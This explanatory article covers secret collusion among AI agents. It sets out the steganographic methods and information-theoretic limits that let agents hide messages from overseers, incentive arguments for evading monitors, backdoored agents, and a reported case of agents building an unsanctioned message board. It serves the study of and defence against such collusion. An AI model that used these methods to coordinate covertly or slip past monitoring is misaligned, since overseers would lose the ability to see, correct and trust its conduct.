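# Secret collusion between AI agents, and multi-agent risk as a cybersecurity problem

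## What is secret collusion between AI agents?

Secret collusion between AI agents is coordination that breaks the rules their designers intended and that the agents disguise from anyone monitoring them. They usually disguise it with steganography, which hides one message inside another that looks innocent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, an analysis by an Oxford-led team, gives the example of two agents that post on a shared message board. An overseer reads every post and sees ordinary text, while the agents get a second meaning from the same posts. Even a complete log of the agents' messages doesn't reveal the collusion to the overseer.

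### Agents, principals and overseers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, acknowledges that "AI agent" has no settled definition. Its working description is a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, has a stricter definition. It requires an agent to run in a loop in which a language model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops does not meet this definition. The loop matters for collusion because it gives an agent many chances to send something to another agent, see how it responds, and adjust.

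A multi-agent system is two or more agents connected so that each agent's behaviour can depend on the others. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a connection, including a file that one agent writes and another reads later. Two agents that have never exchanged a message can therefore form a multi-agent system if they work in the same folder or sell in the same market.

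Each agent has a principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. The agents in an insurer's internal claims pipeline all have the same principal, while those in an online marketplace may act for competitors. The overseer is the person or program that watches the agents for unwanted behaviour. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a passive overseer, who only reads, from an active one, who can also insert messages or alter the agents. Either kind may see only the messages or also the agents' internal states. A passive overseer who sees only the messages is in the weakest position, and anyone who deals with agents that belong to somebody else is in roughly the same one.

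### Whose rules does collusion break?

Motwani and colleagues define collusion as coordination that deviates from the rules the system's designer intended. In secret collusion, the agents also conceal this coordination by communicating through hidden channels that look innocuous.

Other researchers define collusion differently. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) gives the usual definition from the study of human institutions, a coordinated deviation from rules or norms that wins an advantage at the expense of others. Unlike the designer's-rules definition, this one requires a victim. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023) offered a general formal account in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), they start from three common ingredients (secret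 agreement, intention, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense) and build their definition on the last, so that agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. The later paper objects that this leaves out a crucial requirement, that the agents communicate, explicitly or implicitly.

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a language model intends anything, so a definition of secret collusion that required intent would be hard to use. Motwani and colleagues do not require it. They argue that secret collusion could arise merely because training pushed the agents towards an objective that failed to capture what their principals wanted. Reid and colleagues likewise use words such as "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without claiming that the agents have human-like understanding or moral agency.

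If collusion does not require intention, it depends on whether the agents broke a rule. Suppose two rival shops each use a pricing agent, and the agents settle on high prices. Both shopkeepers may be pleased, because the agents have served them well, but the agents have broken the rules of the marketplace or competition law. So when agents act for different principals, "the designer's intended rules" has to mean the rules of the shared setting. Reid and colleagues adopt this reading when they describe algorithmic collusion as coordinated behaviour that the common framework prohibits.

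### Encryption, steganography, back channels and silent coordination

People often run together several things that an overseer would have to handle quite differently.

Encryption makes a message unreadable to outsiders but does not hide that the message exists. If two agents exchange scrambled characters, the overseer knows they are communicating and can block the messages or demand the key. In Motwani and colleagues' model, agents may use encryption freely as long as the overseer can decrypt it.

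Steganography hides the existence of a message. *Secret Collusion*, a plain-language blog post on the same research, traces the first recorded examples to Herodotus. In one, Histiaeus shaved a servant's head, marked a message on the scalp, and sent the man off once his hair had grown back. Motwani and colleagues imagine a modern version, in which an agent passes confidential investment information to a user inside an apparent weather report. The weather report is the covertext, the ordinary communication that contains the hidden message. An overseer has no more reason to stop it than any other weather report. Under some conditions the disguise is mathematically perfect, so no amount of computing power could distinguish the doctored report from a clean one.

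A third possibility is that agents send undisguised messages over an unsanctioned channel, one that the system's designers did not mean them to have. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that did this in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they improvised a message board in a software service they shared, and much of what they posted was more or less plain English. An overseer has to know that such a channel exists, and skill at decoding is of little use against it.

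Finally, agents can coordinate without exchanging messages, which is called tacit collusion. The best-known evidence comes from German petrol stations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites Assad and colleagues, who found that after stations adopted algorithmic pricing, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers. The algorithms were not language models and had no explicit means of communicating. A program that can observe its rival's prices can learn that undercutting them is unprofitable, and if the rival's program learns the same, prices stay high. Because the programs never made an agreement, an overseer could not detect the coordination by searching their communications for one.

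Silent coordination and steganography are harder to separate than these examples suggest. Reid and colleagues note that agents could hide a signal in their actions instead of their words, for instance in the size or timing of their bids. If a price can also be a message, a run of high prices might look much the same from outside whether two agents were signalling or simply adapting to each other. The difference matters for the remedy, because rewriting or filtering messages does not stop collusion that doesn't rely on them.

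### The confinement problem and the prisoners' problem

The worry is decades older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it did not pass the data to whoever owned the program. He observed that a leak is harder to detect than a wrong answer, because the wrong answer is itself evidence of a fault, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

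Some of the ways to leak information on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing to a file that the program's owner can collect later. Less obviously, the program could encode information in the bill for its services, since its owner has to receive a copy. It could also vary the load it puts on the machine while a second program monitors the machine's performance. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, meaning one "not intended for information transfer at all". The bill is instead a legitimate document with hidden information added, so it is a closer precedent for the doctored weather report.

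Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but Lampson thought this quite impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. A better rule was to let the customer determine everything the program put into its legitimate and covert channels, and to have the operating system enforce this. Enforcement might take a lot of resources, so a less demanding option for customers willing to tolerate some leakage was to limit how much information the covert channels could carry.

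Ten years later Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories told the story with people in place of programs. Two accomplices are held in widely separated cells and can write to each other only through couriers who work for the warden. The warden reads every letter. He is fairly sure that they want to plan an escape, but he lets them write because he hopes to trick one of them into accepting a forged or altered letter. The prisoners accept these terms because they cannot plan without writing. They need a "subliminal channel", a way to hide messages in letters that look innocent to the warden. They also need a way to recognise each other's genuine letters, since they expect forgeries. Cryptographers later named the prisoners Alice and Bob and made explicit that they cannot simply use a cipher, because the warden will put both of them in solitary confinement if he detects one.

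The story carries over to AI agents, with one difference that makes the overseer's job harder. Simmons's warden could have stopped the prisoners' messages at any time and lost only his chance to deceive them. A principal who gives several agents a joint task usually cannot stop their messages, because the agents need them to do the task.

### From a 2023 workshop to the Oxford analysis

Researchers connected this older material with language models at *Multi-Agent Security*, a workshop that Schroeder de Witt, Milani and colleagues organised at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2023. In their NeurIPS announcement, the organisers complained that people in cybersecurity, AI capabilities, AI safety and policy had few places to share what they knew, and proposed a field that would connect them. At the workshop, Motwani et al. (2023) presented *A Perfect Collusion Benchmark*,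 a variant of Simmons's prisoners' problem with language-model agents as the prisoners. They suggested using it to study how easily agents learn to use steganographic tools, and whether rewording the agents' messages in transit would stop them. Foxabbott and colleagues presented their definition of collusion at the same workshop. In the keynote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Lewis Hammond (2023) previewed a report arguing that systems of many advanced agents pose qualitatively different risks from single agents, and that too few people were working on them.

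The 2024 paper by Motwani and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS that December, made secret collusion a research topic of its own. It provided the definitions above, a formal threat model (a statement of who might attack, with what abilities, and what needs protecting) and a set of tests for language models. The researchers reported that the models of the time had limited steganographic skill, but that it was improving quickly.

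Christian Schroeder de Witt, the last-named author of that paper, published the first version of *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* alone in May 2025. Three months later, *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) turned some of the research into practical advice for users of a guide from OWASP, a non-profit whose security checklists many software developers follow. A much larger revision of *Open Challenges*, with 24 authors, appeared in April 2026. It sorts the dangers of interacting agents into ten classes, including collusion.

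Several of these papers share the same few researchers. Schroeder de Witt helped to organise the workshop, co-wrote the 2024 paper and leads the Oxford analysis, and Hammond co-wrote both the Foxabbott and the Motwani papers. The University of Oxford describes multi-agent security as a field that Schroeder de Witt "recently defined". Such overlap is not unusual in a young subject, but it means that agreement between these papers carries less weight than agreement between groups that had started separately.

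### Three threats, most of them still ahead

The Oxford analysis opens with three threats. Agents could set up hidden channels, like the two on the message board. They could coordinate attacks in which each action looks innocuous, so that a monitor that judges actions one at a time lets them all through. And they could manipulate markets or social media by exploiting information asymmetries, where one party knows something the others do not.

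Of these, only the hidden channel is secret collusion in the strict sense. An attack in parts does not require the agents to conspire, because one person can give the harmless-looking pieces to several obedient models without showing any of them the whole task. A market manipulator might need only better information and many accounts. The three belong together because in each case an overseer is liable to check posts, actions or accounts one at a time and pass them all, when the harm comes from their combination.

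Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call their stance anticipatory because they describe threats that interaction between agents makes possible but attackers have not yet widely exploited, as well as known incidents. There are few real cases to check this approach against, so it relies heavily on mathematical proofs and laboratory experiments. The OpenAI agents' improvised board provided one such case three months after the revision came out, but those agents wrote openly in a forbidden place rather than hiding their messages.

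Lampson's remark about leaks partly answers the objection that few cases are known. If a well-hidden message leaves its victim with no sign of it, we would expect few known cases whether such messages were rare or successfully hidden. This is a fair point, but it can't support much of the argument, because by the same reasoning no absence of incidents, however long, would count against the threat.

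## How can an ordinary message carry a hidden one, and when can no observer tell?

A writer who can phrase something in several equally natural ways can use the choice of phrasing to send a hidden message. Suppose an agent opens every post on a message board with either "Hi" or "Hello", and readers have no reason to expect one more than the other. If another agent knows that "Hi" means yes and "Hello" means no, the first agent can answer one yes-or-no question with each greeting, which is one bit of information. Both greetings are ordinary, so anyone who doesn't know the code sees nothing odd.

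### How much can a message hide?

The amount depends on how unpredictable the choice is. Information theorists measure this by entropy, which for options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits.

A choice between two equally likely greetings has an entropy of one bit. If the agent normally writes "Hi" nine times out of ten and "Hello" otherwise, the entropy drops to about 0.47 bits. The agent could still send a full bit per post by using both greetings equally often, but it would then write "Hello" five times as often as usual, and an overseer might notice. To stay hidden, it has to keep using each greeting as often as before, which limits it to an average of about 0.47 bits per post. An agent that always writes "Hi" can't hide anything in its greeting.

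The entropy of the source also limits how many bits an undetectable scheme can hide in whole texts. Ryabko and Ryabko (2008) proved in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* that, for a large class of sources, an undetectable scheme can bring the number of hidden bits per covertext arbitrarily close to this limit as the texts get longer.

Language models make this entropy unusually easy to calculate, because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and give every possible next token a probability. Speech and image models can work in much the same way. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) reports a measured average of only 0.35 bits per token for a speech model. But the audio has 24,000 tokens a second, so a 30-second voicemail could hide about 252,000 bits, or 32 kilobytes, which is enough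 for some 5,000 words of plain text. The paper puts the figure at 225 kilobytes, which looks like a slip for kilobits.

### What must sender and receiver share?

According to Motwani and colleagues, the sender and receiver of a hidden message have to agree on a set of possible messages, a rule for encoding them and a rule for decoding them. They may manage this without discussing it if their common knowledge makes one option obvious, just as two people who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station.

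What else they need depends on how capable an observer they have to fool. Motwani and colleagues sort steganography into three families on this basis.

| Family | Observer it can defeat | What sender and receiver must share |
|---|---|---|
| Covertext modification | One with limited perception or imperfect tools | The channel's alphabet and the encoding and decoding rules |
| Complexity-theoretic steganography | One with limited computing power | The alphabet and rules, the sampling temperature, and either public keys or a pseudorandom generator |
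| Information-theoretic steganography | Any observer, however powerful | The alphabet and rules, the sampling temperature, and a one-time pad |

The sampling temperature is a setting that controls how often a language model picks less likely words. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret into a long string that looks random to anyone with limited computing power. A one-time pad is a truly random key that is the same length as the message and is used only once.

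Covertext modification is probably the oldest of the three. The sender alters an existing text to hide a message in it, hoping the overseer won't notice. There is no proof that the changes are undetectable, but the method can still work against a careless overseer.

Complexity-theoretic steganography has security proofs, but they are conditional. In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn defined a scheme as secure if no observer with realistic computing power can distinguish its output from the channel's ordinary traffic. They proved that secure schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. In a later version under the same title, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford argued that one-way functions are also necessary. Berndt and Liśkiewicz, in *Hard Communication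 Channels for Steganography*, point to a protocol that refutes this, because its security doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. However, the protocol doesn't run in polynomial time, which normally means it is too slow to use. In practice, then, a hidden message of this kind is about as safe as the cryptography behind it.

### Why does a key matter?

A secret code alone gives little protection, because the overseer might work it out. An overseer who learns what "Hi" and "Hello" stand for can decode every post on the board. Innocent posts will decode to a meaningless string of yeses and noes, while posts with a hidden message will decode to something that makes sense. Encrypting the message with a shared key defeats this test, because the hidden message then also looks random to anyone without the key.

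Two parties with no shared secret can't hide a message from an observer with unlimited computing power, as *Public-Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004) explains. If the receiver has no information that the observer lacks, a powerful enough observer can decode anything the receiver can.

A one-time pad solves the problem, but every hidden bit uses up a bit of key, so the key runs out quickly. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (2009) describes the usual compromise, in which the parties share a short random seed and stretch it to cover longer messages. This is secure only against observers with limited computing power, and against those observers public keys can replace the shared secret. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) weaken the requirement further, with a result on undetectable conversations between AI agents that have not agreed on a key beforehand.

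Keeping agents from exchanging secrets in advance may not be enough to prevent hidden communication. It rules out a guarantee that no possible observer could detect the message, but most conspirators would need only a guarantee against every observer who actually exists.

### When is a hidden message undetectable?

The standard definition comes from Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, the full version of a paper from 1998. Cachin treated the warden in Simmons's prisoners' problem as a statistician. The warden sees a message and has to decide between two explanations, that the sender is innocent or that the sender is hiding something. Let P_C be the distribution of innocent messages, meaning the probability of each possible message when the sender has nothing to hide, and let P_S be the distribution of messages with hidden content. The security of the scheme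 is the relative entropy between them,

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log [P_C(x) / P_S(x)],

where the sum runs over every possible message x. D is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Cachin called a scheme ε-secure if D is at most ε, and perfectly secure if D = 0. Under perfect security, an observer who knows both distributions exactly and has unlimited computing power still does no better than someone who guesses without reading the message.

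The greetings show what a small but positive D means. An innocent agent writes "Hi" half the time. Suppose that an agent with hidden messages ends up writing it 60% of the time. D is then about 0.02 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. (Cachin counted in bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.)

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how well an overseer can detect such a slight difference. The hit rate is the share of message-bearing posts that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent posts that it flags. Whatever rule the overseer follows, the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most √(D/2), with D in nats. For D = 0.02, the limit is √0.01, or 0.1. The overseer in the example can reach this limit by flagging every "Hi", which catches 60% of the message-bearing posts but also flags 50% of the innocent ones, too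 many for a message board to function.

### What happens over many messages?

Each additional post gives the overseer more evidence, because the relative entropies of independent messages add up. Over 50 posts by the same agent, D is 50 × 0.02 = 1, and the ceiling rises to √0.5, or about 0.71. The overseer won't necessarily reach it. In the greeting example, the best rule is to flag any agent that writes "Hi" at least 28 times in 50 posts. This rule catches about 77% of the agents with hidden messages and wrongly flags about 24% of the innocent ones, a gap of 0.53. At 100 posts, the ceiling reaches 1 and no longer constrains the overseer.

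Cachin also considered an overseer who must never accuse an innocent sender, as one might require to protect ordinary users. Such an overseer misses a hidden message with probability at least e^−D, again with D in nats. For D = 0.02, the overseer misses at least 98% of single hidden messages, and even after 50 posts still misses at least 37% of the agents that are hiding something. In the greeting example, the overseer does worse than this bound suggests and can never accuse anyone, because an innocent agent could produce any sequence of greetings, however unlikely.

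An overseer who accepts a fixed rate of false alarms does much better in the long run. By Stein's lemma, which Cachin applied to this setting, the lowest achievable miss rate shrinks exponentially as independent messages accumulate, at a rate set by D. When D = 0.02, the miss rate eventually halves about every 35 messages. A slightly imperfect scheme can therefore be safe for an agent that posts twice but fail for one that posts all day.

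If D is zero for the conversation as a whole, and not just for each message, the ceiling stays at zero however many messages are sent. Suppose an agent's posts come in pairs, and the second greeting in each pair always matches the first. Each post looks normal by itself, with "Hi" and "Hello" equally common, but an overseer who compares the posts will soon see the pattern. For this reason, Cachin treated a series of dependent messages as one long message. This is also why a one-time pad can safely be used only once, since a second message under the same key is related to the first.

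### Has anyone achieved perfect security?

In a sense Cachin had already done so in 1998, for a channel that normally carries random bits. A message encrypted with a one-time pad looks exactly like random bits, so D is zero. But Cachin acknowledged that "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption". The mathematics guarantees only that the hidden message resembles the innocent traffic assumed in the model. It does not establish whether such traffic exists in practice or whether an overseer would tolerate it.

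Ryabko and Ryabko extended perfect security to sources with limited memory, in which each symbol depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones. The sender needs to know that number but not the source's probabilities. They also showed that some assumption about the source is unavoidable. The limited-memory assumption fits human language poorly, because the right word on one page can depend on a name from ten pages earlier.

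Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues removed the restriction on the source's structure but assumed that its probabilities are known. They proved that a scheme is perfectly secure exactly when it corresponds to a coupling, a way of pairing two probability distributions that leaves both unchanged. The pairings with the least entropy hide the most information. The researchers tested the idea on the generative models GPT-2 (text), WaveRNN (speech) and Image Transformer (pictures). On all three, the D they measured was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while three earlier methods produced values of D many orders of magnitude larger. The new method also generally hid more bits per token than the earlier ones.

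The proof covers any distribution that the parties know, so GPT-2's age does not affect it. The researchers suggested that statistical detection may have little value within Cachin's model, and this is hard to dispute if the model's assumptions hold.

The assumptions are demanding. Sender and receiver must already share a private key, exchanged over a secure channel. Everyone, including the adversary, must know the exact distribution of innocent text. The adversary can only watch, and the text must arrive unaltered. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues call exact knowledge of the distribution "often unrealistic", because generative models still struggled to reproduce complex distributions and what counts as normal content shifts over time and with outside events. They add that such shifts make it harder for an adversary to spot anomalies.

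### Do deployed agents meet these conditions?

Exact knowledge of the distribution is a more realistic assumption for AI agents than for people. If a program has to pass as a human writer, any difference between its model of human writing and actual human writing makes D positive, and the evidence accumulates as it writes more. But when everyone expects posts from a language model, the innocent text is that model's output, and whoever runs the model can calculate its probabilities.

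The receiver also has to know the model's probabilities, which is a serious obstacle. These depend on all of the model's input, including its principal's instructions and any documents it has just read. Two agents that work for rival companies usually see different material and may run on different models, while agents inside one company's system have much more in common. Many agents also receive only the finished text from their model, without its probabilities. Motwani and colleagues found limited skill in the models of 2024, and it did not extend to the advanced schemes.

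The overseer faces the same obstacle. Cachin's warden knows the exact probability of each innocent message, but the operator of a marketplace doesn't know what instructions each trading agent has received and can only estimate how an honest one would write. Pinsker's ceiling applies to a perfectly informed overseer, so a real one will often fall well short of it. Agents may therefore not need perfect security to go unnoticed, and even a crude scheme with a sizeable D could go undetected for a long time if nobody has a good estimate of P_C.

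Shared keys are plausible only in some settings. For example, a developer or principal who wanted two agents to collude could give both the same secret. In the message-board example from *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, the agents can communicate covertly because both have undetectable backdoors, hidden behaviours that somebody built into them. This requires an attacker to have tampered with both agents before they met, which is more demanding than two ordinary agents finding each other on a board and starting to conspire. Agents may not need such help, since *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that some pairs developed a covert convention through repeated interaction. But there is no proof that such a convention is undetectable.

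The assumption that an overseer passively reads messages is often false, and an overseer can choose to alter them. A platform that summarises or rewords posts before delivering them destroys hidden messages that depend on exact wording, although agents can still hide information in their choice of what to say.

Finally, D compares only messages. When the University of Oxford announced the perfect-security result, it suggested that the method could help journalists and aid workers in countries where encryption is illegal, but warned that the authorities might find a steganography app on the user's phone. An AI agent may leave similar traces in the record of the tools it used or the code it ran, and its developer can inspect its internal activity. Under Cachin's assumptions, a complete log of the messages can reveal nothing, as *Open Challenges* warns, but an overseer who can see more than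 the messages may still have evidence.

### Is a small leak a small harm?

Entropy limits how many bits an agent can hide, so one precaution is to leave the agent very little choice, much like Lampson's less demanding option. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that this precaution is much weaker against agents that can reason about what to leak.

Lampson's program might leak an arbitrary fragment of a customer's file, and most fragments are harmless. A strategic agent can instead pick the most damaging fact and use the whole channel to send it. Often this fact is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. If the sender and receiver both know which question matters, the hidden message only has to carry the answer, and one greeting is enough for that.

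A passive monitor that compares an agent's messages with their usual distribution may detect no change even while the agent leaks information about its private state. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) examines this gap.

Schroeder de Witt argues that a cap on hidden bits limits harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender is not strategic, the two parties lack the common knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available. If the first two don't hold, the third can be a severe requirement. Whether a person has a medical condition that affects one in a hundred people has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the overseer would have to push the channel's total capacity below that.

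The argument is purely theoretical, and it applies to secrets that fit into a few bits. When the harm depends on how much data leaks, Lampson's precaution works as well as before. At one hidden bit per post, an agent would need eight billion posts to leak a one-gigabyte customer database.

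## Why would AI agents hide messages, and how well can they do it?

Motwani and colleagues argue that secrecy can be the highest-scoring option even for agents that have no goal of deceiving anyone, although hiding a message takes effort and gains an agent nothing if it could have said the same thing openly. The argument is only a few lines long and depends entirely on two assumptions.

### The incentive argument

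An agent's objective, J, often has two parts. One is the primary goal, g, such as increasing the value of an investment portfolio. The other, h, covers the conditions on how the agent may pursue that goal, such as not committing fraud. For simplicity, Motwani and colleagues add the two, so that J = g + h. They then compare three ways in which a group of agents could behave: normally, in open collusion, or in secret collusion. Their assumptions are:

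- Collusion helps with the primary goal, and helps equally whether or not it is secret: g(secret) = g(open) > g(normal).
- Agents lose points for colluding only if someone catches them, and nobody catches the secret colluders: h(secret) = h(normal) > h(open).

It follows that J(secret) > J(normal). The secret colluders do better on the primary goal than honest agents and lose nothing on the conditions.

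Motwani and colleagues also conclude that J(normal) > J(open), but this doesn't follow from the two assumptions. Open collusion scores worse than honest work only if the penalty is larger than the gain. The main result holds despite this error, but agents may collude openly if the penalty is light.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for honest work and 14 for collusion, but loses 8 if it is caught. If the overseer always catches open collusion, the agent ends up with 14 − 8 = 6, so honesty is better. Perfectly hidden collusion earns the full 14. If the overseer catches hidden collusion with probability p, the agent earns 14 − 8p on average, which is more than 10 when p is below one half. In general, hidden collusion is better for the agent than honesty when the chance of detection is less than the extra points from colluding divided by the penalty, which here is 4/8.

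The overseer can lower this threshold. If agents that get caught also lose their 4 extra points, the average falls to 14 − 12p, and secrecy is worthwhile only when p is below one third. If they keep the extra points but the penalty rises to 40, the threshold drops to one tenth. Hiding messages can also reduce the agents' gain, which the assumption g(secret) = g(open) leaves out. Motwani and colleagues note that a hidden channel generally carries less information than an open one. If the agents lose 2 of their 4 extra points that way, the original penalty of 8 deters them once p reaches one quarter.

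The chance of detection also rises with the number of hidden messages, so agents have the strongest incentive to hide messages when they need only a few.

### When do the assumptions hold?

Training can lead agents to hide messages even if they never plan to deceive the overseer or have any concept of one. Suppose a developer trains two agents together over thousands of practice runs, and in some runs one agent's choice of words happens to give the other a useful hint that the rules forbid. The run scores 14 if the overseer misses the hint and 6 if the overseer notices it. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, so the agents end up using the hints that the overseer misses.

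An optimist should question the assumption about penalties, h(secret) = h(normal). It holds if the agents' objective includes only the enforcement of the rule. If training had made an agent value the rule itself, it would also lose points for breaking the rule in secret. If an agent lost 6 points for any breach, seen or unseen, secret collusion would earn it 8 and honest work would still earn 10. Motwani and colleagues doubt that developers can count on training to do this. Conditions such as "don't make unethical investments" are hard to write down, so developers often teach them by having people rate the model's behaviour, and raters can't mark down hidden messages they don't notice.

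Agents gain from a hidden channel when a rule keeps one of them from information it could use. In many tasks, agents may discuss everything relevant to their work, so they have nothing to gain from colluding. *Despite Instructions* gives the example of two agents that coordinate a military evacuation. One has classified intelligence about enemy positions, and the other plans the routes but isn't cleared to see it. If both are rewarded for bringing people home safely, leaking the intelligence improves both scores. The confidentiality rule exists to protect whoever supplied the intelligence, but that person's safety doesn't affect either score.

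To bother hiding their messages, agents also need a reason to expect that somebody else is reading them. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 left much of what they posted on their improvised board undisguised.

### Would a large group keep the secret?

The inequality compares joint strategies, as if the agents chose one together. It doesn't explain how they would agree, or why none of them would expose the others. Drexler (2019) addresses this gap in the best-known case against inevitable collusion, *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report argues that even superintelligent systems would collude only under certain conditions, and that designers can choose the opposite conditions. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later restatement with comments from 2025, lists the same conditions.

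| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents |
| A plan that works even if some agents refuse | A plan that fails unless every agent joins |
| Similar agents with shared histories and objectives | Diverse agents, some with opposing objectives |
| Free communication | Communication through a few limited routes |
| Repeated decisions whose results the agents can observe | One-off decisions with little to observe |
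| Common knowledge of these circumstances | No shared knowledge of the strategic situation |

Drexler pointed out that the right-hand column often describes good engineering anyway. Someone who wants reliable answers from AI systems will ask several different systems for proposals and have others look for faults in those proposals. They will give each system only the information its task requires. Any one critic can expose a deceptive proposal, so the colluders would have to win over all of them.

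How much extra critics help depends on how diverse they are. Suppose ten critics each have an independent 20% chance of exposing a plot. The plot survives all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the ten are instead copies of one model and always react identically, the plot survives with probability 80%, the same as with a single critic.

Copies are therefore the obvious difficulty for Drexler's proposal. He already lists similarity as an advantage for colluders, so the objection is mainly practical, since the easiest way to build a large system is to run one good model many times. Motwani and colleagues point out that if all the agents have identical parameters and know it, everything stored in those parameters counts as common knowledge among them. An agent can ask itself what it would do in another's place and expect the other to do the same. Copies with the same goal also lack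 a rival's motive for informing on each other.

Experiments in *Despite Instructions* confirm some of this. Researchers separately asked fresh copies of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to match secret values with a set of ordinary sentences. For one set, the copies acting as senders and those acting as receivers favoured the same matching, so a new receiver could read every message without practice. When the researchers gave the sender a conflicting matching, a new receiver at first got every message wrong, and feedback corrected this only by the eighth round. The head start depended on the subject matter of the sentences. With two other sets, the copies learned no faster early on than a simple guessing strategy with no initial preference.

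Relying on AI critics has a further problem. Motwani and colleagues observe that several approaches to AI safety, including oversight by other AI systems, work only if those systems can't cooperate undetected. A design with checks and balances is one of these approaches, so its builder has to test for hidden cooperation.

Drexler's argument refutes the claim that advanced AI systems are bound to collude whatever their designers do. It is much less reassuring about systems that people build for other reasons. The agents in one company's software are often copies, and they usually remember their earlier exchanges because memory makes them more useful. Agents in an open marketplace may be more varied, but they deal with each other repeatedly and can watch the results, so the marketplace partly fits the left-hand column.

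### Training, instructions and sabotage

Agents might end up sending hidden messages for quite different reasons, and evidence about one of them often reveals little about the others.

The incentive argument describes agents under training pressure. *Despite Instructions* cites experiments from 2016 and 2017 in which agents trained together by trial and error invented their own signals. It also describes a more recent experiment by Mathew and colleagues (2025), in which collusion emerged because it was useful to the agents, even though the models' parameters never changed. Instead, separate learner models read batches of labelled results and rewrote the acting agents' instructions. Freezing a model's parameters therefore doesn't remove the pressure if an automatic process keeps adjusting its instructions to raise its score.

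A person may tell two agents to communicate secretly. The motive is then the person's, so the incentive argument doesn't apply. Whether the agents do it depends on whether they have the skill and whether they refuse. Many laboratory tests likewise tell a model to hide something and measure how well it does, so a high score doesn't show that the model would try it unasked.

An attacker may also have planted the behaviour, as in the message-board example from *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, where both agents have backdoors. Ordinary tests may miss a backdoor because the model can behave normally until it encounters the attacker's trigger. A better training reward would not help against this, and a search for tampering would not reveal agents that had developed a convention by themselves.

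### What could the models of 2024 do?

Motwani and colleagues measured skill at hiding messages with a set of tests called CASE (Collusion and Steganographic Evaluation). They ran it on six language models, from GPT-2, already old at the time, to GPT-4, then among the most capable.

One group of tests measured how often two copies of a model chose the same scheme for encoding and decoding messages without discussing it first. The researchers told each copy that its partner was a clone, and they ran separate tests for simple schemes, complex schemes and schemes written as computer code.

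Another test was a version of the prisoners' problem. The sender had to convey a randomly chosen word to the receiver in a message that an overseer would intercept. Both had read a short passage that the overseer hadn't. The researchers took these passages from Wikipedia articles written in December 2023, so that no model could have seen them in training. The pair succeeded if the receiver identified the word and the overseer didn't.

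| Model | Agreed on a simple scheme | Agreed on a complex scheme | Agreed on a scheme in code | Got a word past the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | – | – | – | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 16% | 12% | 9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8% | 4% | 20% | 7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12% | 8% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 6% | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 16% | 22% | 26% |

Motwani and colleagues concluded that these skills rise with a model's general ability, sometimes in sudden jumps. Their results for simple schemes and basic ciphers fit this well. GPT-4 could encode and correctly decode text in a common computer format 92% of the time, while every other model scored zero. They also reported a strong correlation for complex schemes, but their own figures barely support this. GPT-4 only tied with Llama 2 7B, one of the weakest models in the group, and the much larger version of Llama 2 did worse than either.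 On schemes in code, Mixtral beat GPT-4.

The 26% also needs careful interpretation, because the test measured whether the content stayed secret, not whether the message looked innocent. In the example that Motwani and colleagues give, the overseer was told that the message concealed a word and only had to name it. A pair could therefore succeed with an obviously suspicious message, as long as the overseer guessed the wrong word. However, the overseer lacked the background that the sender and receiver shared, as a real overseer might well.

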